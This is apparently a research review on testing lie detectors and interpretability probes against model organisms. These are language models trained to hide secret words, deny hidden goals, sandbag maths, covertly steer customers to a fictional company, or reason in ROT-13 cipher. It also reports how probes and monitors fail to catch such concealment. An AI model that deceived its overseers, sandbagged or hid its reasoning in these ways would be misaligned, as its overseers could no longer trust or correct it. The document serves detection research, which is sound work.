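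A model's belief can also vary by task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The physics problems, but not the critique, are good positive cases for a detector meant to show which law the model relies on.

### Organisms that may have learned only a reflex

Model organisms with secrets and hidden goals are harder to check, because their developers have trained them to deny having either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether such models have the beliefs that researchers attribute to them. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words in response to a cue, with no belief involved.

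Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. For AuditBench and two families of models that deliberately underperform, the developers had checked only that the trained behaviour appeared. The guessing-game models could have learned which hints to give without representing the secret word. The evidence was best for the gender models, which their developers had tested on new questions that depended implicitly on the user's gender. But when Cooney and colleagues wrote more questions of this kind, the original "female" model assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

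The base model may be part of the problem. Many model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, and it claimed to have a hidden objective although none had been planted. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had not been trained to show, it confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A confession from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence that the planting worked.

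The team built 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each organism, the team wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and used it to collect the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. After another model made small corrections to the responses, the team trained the Qwen model on them without the system prompt. The behaviours include assuming that the user is female, inventing academic citations on AI safety, and underperforming on maths questions asked in English. The finished models reason openly about the secret and then deny it in their answers. The team discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

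Since the training data included reasoning, the models might only have learned to recite it. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender and maths models new questions that make the belief relevant without asking about it, such as a request to translate a sentence into a language where the verb form depends on the user's gender. The Qwen 3.5 gender models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 ones in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, some of them disguised as interview puzzles. The 60% is hard to interpret because many of the gender questions have acceptable answers that don't use the user's gender, so even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

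The team then tested lie detectors on these organisms, and on ordinary models that had been told to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, for which chance is 0.5:

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
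| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of this drop comes from the thresholds. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers on the organisms.

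They also put the gender secret in the base model's system prompt, without any training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance there either, so their poor results on the gender organisms can be explained without assuming that the planting failed. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Fine-tuning might have altered the activations the probe depends on, or planted the secret less firmly than the prompt did.

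A language model that judged the written reasoning together with the answer scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this score is partly an artefact of how they selected responses. They kept only those whose reasoning visibly showed the belief, and the judge then looked for the belief in that same reasoning. The selection may also have helped activation detectors, because the model processes its own written reasoning before it answers. Responses that used the secret without mentioning it would have been excluded, although activation detectors are most needed for these cases.

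### A miss that may be correct

Better probes recovered much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a statement contradicted by the earlier conversation or common knowledge. They applied these probes to seven of the institute's organisms and one of their own. Each model denied having its actual hidden goal and also denied having goals it didn't have, and the probe had to tell the false denials from the true ones. The researchers first removed the models' written reasoning.

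AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight model organisms and just over 0.8 on the two gender models. Much of the earlier drop was therefore probably due to the detectors rather than to models failing to take up what was planted.

The maths model was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that the model may not believe it has the goal at the moment someone asks. They cite evidence from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

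Their explanation is plausible, since a model could reason about underperforming whenever it does maths and still not connect this with a question about its goals. However, the example also puts evidence against the denial into the conversation, and the probes were trained mainly on statements that conflict with the conversation. The rise to 0.93 may only show that the probe can detect such a conflict, so it remains unclear what the model believed without the example. Activation oracles use the same kind of data as the probe and may share its weaknesses.

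The researchers' own model organism gives clearer evidence that planted behaviour can be active in one context and inactive in another, because they trained in this difference before running the probe. For the maths model, they inferred it after the probe had failed. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt describes a free user, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

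### Counting falsity words

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) needs a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF. They train one model on documents about many false facts, and each document is preceded by its fact inside a tag. The experimenter can then put a new fact in the tag, and the model should treat it as its own knowledge. They measure belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

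Because a model might only have learned to play along, they also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The averages below are for middle layers, just after the model has read the fact:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average falsity count |
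|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, the one it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, new | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The count clearly separates the original model from the trained ones, and refitting the lens to each trained model did not change this. The count is much less informative about individual facts. After a user objected twice, the prompt-conditioned model still held the false fact in 47% of conversations, but its falsity count did not predict which facts it would keep (correlation 0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.26). Training also lowered the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so a low count may partly reflect a general decline in falsity words.

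Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, even in the reasoning. This raised the belief rate in several tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 100%. The same problem arises if an experimenter keeps adjusting a planting recipe until the result passes a particular probe.

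Ordinary SDF has another side effect that can make a plant look more successful than it is. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real or fictional, and asked the same about real things of the same type, such as olivine. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. Across 25 models, each trained on a single false fact, the average was 34.3%. Confidence in the real things hardly changed, so the gap between real and invented shrank from 0.938 to 0.620. For the prompt-conditioned model, the gap was 0.842. A model might accept 450°F partly because SDF has made it more willing to accept unfamiliar claims in general.

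### When the probe and the plant certify each other

Truth probes and the Jacobian lens provide reasonable evidence of whether a model holds a fact. But using the same models to validate a truth probe or a lens is circular if the check that they hold the planted fact already relied on that method.

An invented example shows how the choice of models to count changes a detector's measured recall. An experimenter plants secrets in 100 models, and the planting works in 80. The detector finds the secret in 60 of those 80, so its true recall is 75%. Counting all 100 models as positive cases lowers the measured recall to 60%, because the 20 failed plants count as misses. Dropping every model in which the detector finds nothing raises it to 100%, however poor the detector is. If the experimenter instead keeps only the 50 models in which a second probe finds the secret, and the detector finds it in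 45 of them, the measured recall is 90%. This figure is too high because the second probe has selected models whose secrets are easy for probes to find.

In the guessing game, the models may give hints without representing the secret word. Evidence from the logit lens that the word is in their activations could answer this objection, but not when the logit lens is the method being validated. One option then is to ask the models how many letters the word has, which hints based on meaning and etymology don't teach.

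Checking a model's beliefs through its written reasoning instead of its activations makes the problem less direct but doesn't remove it. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model believes is a form of lie detection, so experimenters can only use organisms whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. Nobody yet knows whether beliefs that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect. If they are, detection rates measured on verified organisms will overstate how well detectors work on other models.

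### Whether planting makes belief easier to establish

Smith and colleagues think it is about as hard to show that a model holds a planted belief as a natural one. Fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, and the same behaviour can have several causes. It may be a conditioned response, as when a dog learns to whine at the door because this gets it into the garden, with no idea what its owner will conclude. The model may be playing a role. Or it may hold the belief in some contexts but not others, which they think depends more on what the belief is than on how the model acquired it. Concealment training makes checking harder, because it removes the statements that would have shown that the planting worked.

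They suggest planting beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, as in the gender models, whose advice depends on the user's gender. Smith and colleagues caution that role-play could still explain such behaviour. One simple test is to tell the model that it can stop role-playing. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro this, it almost always dropped the characters from a set of implausible scenarios. It was much harder to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, another company's model, after a system prompt had told it that it was. They interpret this as a real change in belief.

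Hollinsworth and colleagues reply by narrowing the target from deceptive intent to statements the model believes are false. They also list conditions that are each enough for belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, or the model may state the fact once the pressure to say otherwise is gone. The last condition is that the model predicts its training data well and could do so only by internalising the fact. This condition would let an experimenter establish a planted belief from the training record. But it is hard to show that internalising the fact was necessary, since a set of reflexes may predict the data just as well. For example, training taught the maths organism to underperform, yet the researchers still concluded that it might not hold the belief when asked.

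Planting information allows comparisons that a natural belief does not. If the "female" and "male" models translate the same sentence into French with different endings, as expected, the training caused the difference. That result alone could still be a reflex. But if the trained gender also changes health advice and other answers unlike the training data, the model is more likely to be using one piece of information throughout than a separate reflex for each. This is good evidence that the model uses the information on those prompts, and a topic detector needs little more, though it doesn't prove belief in the sense that a lie detector requires.

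### Evidence to collect before running the detector

The following checks don't depend on activations, so they can support a test of any detector that does:

1. Write tasks that need the planted fact but never mention it, and make them unlike the training data. Compare the results with the base model's.
2. Use the same recipe to plant the opposite fact, or a different one, in another model. The answers should change with the plant.
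3. Run these checks on the same kind of prompt that will supply the positive cases. Using a goal while doing maths doesn't show that the model is processing it when someone asks about its goals.
4. Challenge the model. Tell it that its training contained something false, ask it to critique a text that assumes the fact, and tell it to stop role-playing.
5. Ask about the plant directly before any concealment training, and ask the base model the same questions to find its rate of false confessions. After concealment training, rely on the model's use of the fact, because its denials are no longer informative.
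6. Test false facts and invented names that nobody planted, to see whether the model has become more credulous in general.
7. Keep the secret out of the check itself. Cooney and colleagues consider a neutral opening such as "The answer is" fairly safe, but one that contains part of the answer may change what the model believes.
8. Set aside at least one test that plays no part in training the model or in tuning the recipe.
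9. Decide which models and prompts count as positive cases before running the detector. Report recall for all of them as well as for those that passed the checks, so that readers can see how much the selection matters.

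## Measuring how well the detector works

A high detector score on the cake organism proves little by itself, even when the organism clearly relies on 450°F. The detector could be responding to a number in the prompt, to anything about baking, or to a general effect of fine-tuning. An experimenter can separate these explanations by running the same prompts through the organism and its base model.

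### Two models and three sets of prompts

Suppose the detector is meant to flag 450°F as the temperature for a cake. Both models read three sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Example for the cake organism |
|---|---|
| Needed and named | "Our bakery bakes its sponges at 450°F. Write the oven's control program." |
| Needed but unnamed | "Write the control program for an oven that bakes sponges." |
| Not needed | "How long does a sponge keep in the fridge?" or "Draft a reminder about a late invoice." |

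When the prompt names the temperature, both models have to process it, so a true topic detector should flag both. When the prompt leaves it out, the organism supplies 450°F from its training and the base model supplies 350°F, so the detector should flag only the organism. It should flag neither model when the task needs no temperature.

A word-spotter, which only recognises words in the text, flags both models when the prompt contains "450°F" and neither model otherwise. An always-on signal flags the organism on every prompt and never flags the base model. A detector for baking in general can seem to work if it is tested only on the organism, but it also flags the base model on baking prompts that don't mention the temperature.

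The scores below are made up. Each is the percentage of prompts that a detector flags in one cell of the design.

| Detector | Organism: named | Organism: unnamed | Organism: not needed | Base: named | Base: unnamed | Base: not needed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic detector | 96 | 71 | 9 | 94 | 6 | 2 | 58 |
| Word-spotter | 96 | 5 | 1 | 95 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-on signal | 97 | 95 | 93 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
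| Baking detector | 97 | 94 | 12 | 96 | 95 | 12 | −1 |

The last column combines four of the six cells:

contrast = (organism unnamed − organism not needed) − (base unnamed − base not needed)

For the topic detector, this is (71 − 9) − (6 − 2) = 58 percentage points. The other three are near zero. Subtracting the "not needed" cells cancels any signal that is always present in the organism, and subtracting the base model cancels any signal the prompt produces in both models.

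The topic detector's recall is 71%, measured only on prompts that don't name the topic. Prompts that do name it are mainly a check that the detector works at all. Including them as positive cases would raise recall to 83.5%, but a keyword search would also catch the added cases. The detector also flags 9% of unrelated prompts on the model organism, compared with 2% on the base model. This difference could be an effect of the fine-tuning.

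The detector should read only the tokens of the prompt, because "450" appears in the text once the organism starts to write its program.

Prompt format also needs care. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. With format and genre partly controlled, the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. If all the unnamed cake prompts ask for code and all the unrelated ones ask for prose, a detector that only picks up coding requests would still get good recall and few false positives on the organism. Comparison with the base model would expose the mistake, but it is easier to mix both kinds of request into every set.

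### An organism with a different plant

A large contrast could still come from a signal unrelated to 450°F. For example, a model might show distinctive activity whenever it works on the subject of its fine-tuning, whatever it learned about that subject. To rule this out, the experimenter can train another organism in the same way on documents that say cakes bake at 250°F. The 450°F detector should flag this organism on the unnamed prompts about as rarely as it flags the base model.

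Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on secret words in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One, the verbalizer, writes a short paragraph about an activation, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Training them together leads the verbalizer to describe the activation's content. The researchers took four open models with published verbalizers and trained three copies of each to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied the verbalizers without further training.

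Four of their prompts ask for the secret without containing any of the three words, so the three organisms for each base model receive exactly the same text. In this shared text, the verbalizer named the organism's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions, depending on the base model, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%.

Neither the wording of the prompt nor a general effect of training on the guessing game can explain the difference. The verbalizer also wasn't merely anticipating the answer, since on Llama 3.3 70B it named the word more often in the user's message (21% of positions) than in the model's reply (15%). However, the experiment had no prompts unrelated to the game, so a permanent trace of each word would produce the same result.

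### A classifier that sees only the text

Some topics are active only while the model writes its answer, so the experimenter has to score the answer's tokens, and the text itself may reveal the topic. To check for this, the experimenter can train a text-only classifier on exactly the text the detector covers, with the same labels. If the classifier does as well as the detector, the test gives no evidence that the activations add anything.

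Any detector looks good when compared with a weak text classifier, so the comparison should use a capable reader. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model receives a secret word and writes a story under instructions not to mention the word or hint at it. By default, the same model then reads the story and tries to name the word in up to 20 rounds. In another condition, the writer has no secret word, which shows how often the reader would guess the word by luck. This happened once across all the models. An experimenter could run a similar test on the organism's answers before claiming that they conceal anything.

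The layout of a conversation can predict the labels. Torrielli and colleagues used 13 simple statistics from each model's processing, such as its uncertainty about the next token, to predict where the verbalizer would mention the subject of interest. They compared these with a classifier that used only a token's position and whether it belonged to the user's message, the reply or the surrounding template. The classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single statistic in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

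One statistic measured how much parts of the model differed in which earlier tokens they used. On a dataset of honest and lying conversations, its AUROC for Gemma 3 27B was 0.717 when the researchers pooled tokens from all conversations, but 0.510, close to chance, when they calculated AUROC within each conversation and averaged the results. The pooled figure came from differences between parts of a conversation, such as messages and replies. Anyone who wants to know which tokens a detector can pick out should report the within-conversation figure.

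### A threshold fixed before the organism is seen

An experimenter who chooses the threshold after seeing the organism's scores can make recall and the false-positive rate look better than they are. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead set the threshold to give at most 1% false positives on neutral chat, then measured how many deceptive responses their probes caught. The equivalent for the cake detector is to choose the threshold on the base model's ordinary conversations before running the organism.

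The same applies to the layer, the token positions and the method of averaging them. In their May 2025 work on secret words, Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 because the word often appeared there. If they found this using the same 20 models they later tested, their scores are somewhat too high. In their October study, they tuned the settings on a separate validation set.

A fixed threshold can stop working after fine-tuning, as it did for the Apollo probe on Cooney and colleagues' model organisms. Also reporting AUROC shows whether a detector can no longer detect its subject or only needs a new threshold, though an overseer who doesn't know what was planted would have no labelled cases for choosing one.

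Bersia and Gaintseva found that activation oracles did worse when trained on the organism's own activations than when trained on the base model's. They asked each oracle for the secret word of models trained to give hints about it, with no ordinary chat in the training data. An oracle trained on the base model's activations named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word.

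The failing oracles still encoded the word, and a probe could read it from their own activations. Undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's middle layers partly restored its answers. An oracle that sees the same concept in every training example can apparently learn not to report it. This is another reason to finish the detector before creating the model organism.

### Detection results on secret words

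Most published results use only part of the crossed design. In May 2025, Cywiński and colleagues used ten prompts to ask each of their 20 secret-word models for hints. For the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability over the response, removed tokens the model had written, and took the highest-ranked remaining tokens as guesses. For the sparse autoencoder, they took the features with the highest average activation and looked up the word each one stood for.

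| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten responses | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilled reply with an empty prompt | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilled reply after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE features, one guess | 35% | 12% |
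| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE features, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Both readouts did better than asking the model, but a language model that read only the hints beat them easily, finding 19 of the 20 words. The logit lens found 15 when allowed five guesses per response, or up to 50 different words for each model. Cywiński and colleagues expect reading the text to work less well on harder secrets, such as a hidden objective. That's plausible, but it can't be tested on these models, because a competent reader could work out the secret from the text without looking at the activations.

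Their October study used a more demanding test. A small language model, the auditor, saw one prompt and response and had to name the secret, with or without information from the activations. The researchers repeated this with information taken from the base model in the same way. The table gives the auditor's scores on ordinary prompts, with the base-model result in brackets:

| Information from activations | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
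|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 (19) | 19 (13) | 68 (52) |
| Tokens nearest the activation | 85 (30) | 49 (27) | 56 (49) |
| Tokens nearest the SAE features | 85 (9) | 35 (14) | 58 (42) |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 62 (19) | 20 (6) | 85 (50) |

The secret-word and gender columns show the percentage of correct guesses, and chance is 50% for gender. The hidden-instruction column shows similarity ratings instead. The auditor made five guesses, GPT-4 rated how similar each was to the real instruction, and the researchers kept the best rating, so a score of 49 doesn't mean that the auditor found 49% of the instructions.

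Activations from the organism doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word, while activations from the base model lowered it by supplying misleading words. This is good evidence that the readouts depend on the planting. But part of the gain may be due to the auditor being a weak text reader. It was Gemma 3 4B, whereas the reader that found 19 of 20 words in May was the larger Gemma 3 12B.

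In the gender experiment, the researchers chose ordinary prompts, such as what to eat before a run, for which the user's gender would rarely matter to the best answer. These prompts are therefore close to the "not needed" set. With SAE descriptions, the auditor still guessed the gender correctly 85% of the time, compared with 87% when the prompt asked about the gender directly. The similar rates suggest an always-on signal, although the model could also have been considering the gender in every piece of advice, as its training encouraged. Either way, the result shows that the model holds the information but provides little evidence about when the model uses it.

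The secret-word models showed the opposite pattern. When a prompt demanded the word, the logit lens raised the auditor's success only from 1% to 4%, whereas success with the lens reached 84% when the prompt asked for hints. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a demand without accessing the word. If so, the detector was right not to report the word in most of these failures. A detector that named the word during every refusal would have scored higher in this study, even though it would have been worse at detecting what the model was processing.

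Prompting methods also did well on these direct questions. In one, the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it may not conceal information because its secrecy training applied to the assistant's side. With this method, the auditor identified the gender in 98% of cases, compared with 87% for the best activation readout, and scored 97 on the hidden instruction, compared with 52. Prompting also failed on the secret word, where its best result was 7%. The activation methods beat the text baseline in most settings but did not beat the best prompting method.

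None of these scores has a false-positive rate in the ordinary sense, because the auditor knew there was a secret and what kind. The oracle gets similar help in the tests in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). For the secret-word models, it is asked what the secret word in the text is, and for the gender models it must choose between "Male" and "Female". An overseer who doesn't know whether a model has a secret needs to know how often the method would report one in a model that has none. The rate at which a verbalizer names another organism's word is closer to that false-positive rate.

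### Concept probes on encoded reasoning

Researchers rarely have a record of when a model was using a secret word. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and its answers in plain English. Here, decoding the reasoning does give a record of which concept the model wrote about at each token.

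Each of the 50 test questions requires two intermediate answers that the question doesn't name. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

To make a probe for "Sally Ride", Fang and Marks ran the model on her name in plain English, took the activation at the last token and subtracted activations for random words. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the probe's direction matched that of each activation in the encoded reasoning. Similarity peaked around the encoded mentions of the concept and was higher there than in a random control. The difference was largest around layer 20. The logit lens worked best much later, around layer 58, where it often showed the English word the model was about to finish writing in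 cipher.

The probe wasn't trained on encoded names, so it wasn't matching strings of letters. But the model had learned to read the cipher, so the name was still in the text as far as the model was concerned. The result is closer to recognising a word in a foreign language than to detecting an unwritten thought. A stricter test would score only the tokens before the name first appears. Fang and Marks didn't set a threshold or report recall and false positives, so their result is evidence that the signal exists but doesn't measure how well a working detector would perform.

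They also warn that their training method may have made the task easy. They translated the original model's reasoning into ROT-13 and trained a small adapter on it, which could have left most of the original activations unchanged. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might not keep its concepts so close to English.

### How much of the score comes from the text

Many evaluations of probes use prompts that openly describe the behaviour under test. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measured how much this helps in three settings: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the textual evidence, which included system prompts and the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

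They also trained model organisms that never described the behaviour in their outputs. On these, the bias probe's AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58, and the sandbagging probe's fell from 0.89 to 0.51, almost chance.

These drops don't prove that the probes were only detecting words. A model may well process sandbagging most intensely while it reads an instruction to sandbag, and filtering removes those tokens. The model organisms may also have learned the behaviour as a reflex, which would leave less for a probe to find. But 0.51 is the more relevant figure for an overseer who wants to catch models that don't describe what they are doing.

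*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a similar result that is harder to interpret. Its probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. An AUROC that far below chance means the probes nearly always ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones, so they were still responding to something in the text. Removing the words may have changed the two groups of prompts in different ways. The paper's other test avoids this problem by using malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, and it revealed further weaknesses in standard probes.

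The cake experiment can apply this idea by adding a fourth set of prompts that mention the temperature in tasks that don't depend on it, such as "Translate 'bake the cake at 450°F' into French." A word-spotter will flag these prompts as readily as the ones where the organism has to set an oven. A true topic detector may flag them too, since the model has to process the number to translate it. The set is therefore most useful for testing detectors meant to show which temperature a model relies on.

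### Counting organisms instead of tokens

A test on 14 organisms with 100 prompts each gives 1,400 results, or many more if the experimenter counts tokens, but these results are not independent. If fine-tuning stored one organism's secret in a form that the detector can't read, the detector will probably miss it on most of the 100 prompts. Running the same organism again mainly makes the estimate for that organism more precise.

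A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

effective sample size = n·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of organisms, k is the number of prompts for each, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same organism. If ρ is 0, the 14 organisms provide 1,400 independent results. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 28. If every prompt on an organism gives the same result, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 14.

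The secret-word organisms of Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the differences between organisms are real. The researchers calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole conversations, which is already more careful than resampling tokens. The table shows how often the verbalizer named the organism's own word across all positions:

| Base model | Average and 95% interval | "moon" | "ship" | "snow" |
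|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% (17.0–22.7) | 26.2% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% (22.1–29.5) | 24.9% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% (22.7–31.0) | 26.3% | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% (12.0–16.7) | 16.2% | 10.0% | 16.6% |

For three of the four base models, at least one organism lies outside the interval for the average. The intervals describe how the results might vary with other conversations, not what would happen with a fourth word.

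Now suppose that a detector finds the planted subject in all 14 organisms. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m) multiplied by itself 14 times. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − m)¹⁴ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

A perfect score on 14 organisms is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 19%. Treating the 1,400 prompts as independent would lower that limit to 0.2%, which is far too optimistic.

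| Organisms tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Each October evaluation set contains 1,000 responses, but the secret-word results come from three model organisms and the gender results from two. The May study has 20 organisms. Finding 15 of 20 words gives a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%.

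False positives need the same treatment. If all 14 organisms share one base model, thousands of clean responses from it are still evidence about a single unplanted model. Each organism can also serve as a negative case for the 13 subjects it wasn't given.

The 19% limit also holds only if the organisms are a random sample of the ones the experimenter cares about, which they rarely are. For example, researchers chose the 14 AuditBench behaviours and trained them into the same Llama model with a few recipes. The calculation accounts for bad luck in drawing 14 organisms from such a collection, but not for the whole collection being unusually easy.

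Splitting the data for a trained probe raises the same issue. Bersia and Gaintseva trained and tested their probes on the same organisms. They had four organisms for each secret word, so they could have trained on three and tested on the fourth. They came close to this in a further experiment, where they trained probes on one type of organism and applied them to other types with the same words. They report that the signal transferred in many conditions. But that experiment left out the unrelated requests, where it matters most whether a probe has found the word or only a mark of the fine-tuning.

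## Ruling out that the detector reads traces of the fine-tuning

The always-on signal in the crossed design is a real risk. In October 2025, Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. The shift is easy to interpret, and measuring it on the first few tokens of random web pages can be enough to work out that a model was trained on cakes. A detector that responds to this shift could flag the cake-trained model while it is drafting an invoice reminder.

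### Finding the planted subject in random web pages

The researchers treated the planted subject as unknown and used only the organism, its base model and ordinary text. Their method has five steps:

1. Run 10,000 web texts through both models and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activation from the organism's at each token, then average these activation differences separately for each position j:

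   δ(j) = average over all texts of [h_organism(j) − h_base(j)]

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one text and keeps what the fine-tuning adds to all of them.
3. Decode each average difference into vocabulary tokens, using the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope runs the organism on a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted vector.
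4. Steer the organism by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its activations at every token while it answers 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The scale is the largest one at which the answers stay coherent.
5. Give the decoded tokens and the steered answers to an AI agent, which has to work out the aim of the fine-tuning.

For a cake organism built on Gemma 3 1B, the decoded tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful", and the steered model answered the request for a joke by explaining how to bake a cake. The agent concluded that the model had been fine-tuned for technical culinary instruction.

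Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms, built on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had false facts planted with synthetic documents, and six were guessing-game models. Another six had learned to give bad advice in one field, such as investment, and misbehaved more widely as a result. The last preferred cats after training on sequences of numbers. A language model judged which of the top 20 decoded tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. At the most informative of the five positions, it judged 20% to 80% of them relevant, depending on the organism and the base model.

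The tokens decoded from the cat model included "cat" and "kitty", although its training data consisted of numbers. This result comes from only one model organism, but it suggests that the trace can encode what a model has learned as well as the vocabulary of its training data.

The agent, based on GPT-5, could also send some prompts to the organism and the base model. A grader scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For a planted fact, a conclusion had to identify the general subject to score a 2 and specific details to score higher.

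| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent found the broad aim much more often than the details, so a detector for cakes in general is probably more susceptible to this artefact than one that has to distinguish 450°F from 350°F.

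The trace is strongest in the first few tokens but continues further into the text. The researchers also tried subtracting the activations of the original pre-trained model, which had no chat training. This was a harder test because the difference then included everything the model had learned in chat training, but the agent identified the planted facts about as well as before.

Chat training alone left little or no readable trace. When the researchers compared three chat models with their pre-trained versions, the differences were generally no more informative than the baselines. The one exception came from a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader counted seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" as relevant to chat. The researchers lacked the real chat training data and used a public dataset instead, which slightly weakens this null result. "Chat" is also so broad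 a subject that 20 tokens might not reveal a trace even if one existed.

Between these extremes, the researchers examined models that other developers had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. These models showed almost no trace, yet an agent that saw the activation differences and sent no prompts still clearly beat the agent with 50 prompts. The strength of the trace therefore seems to depend on how narrow the training data is.

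### Why the shift appears on every text

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting, where a model fits its training data in a way that makes it worse on other data. If all 40,000 training documents are about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. The training data contains no texts on other topics, such as invoices, where doing so could raise its loss.

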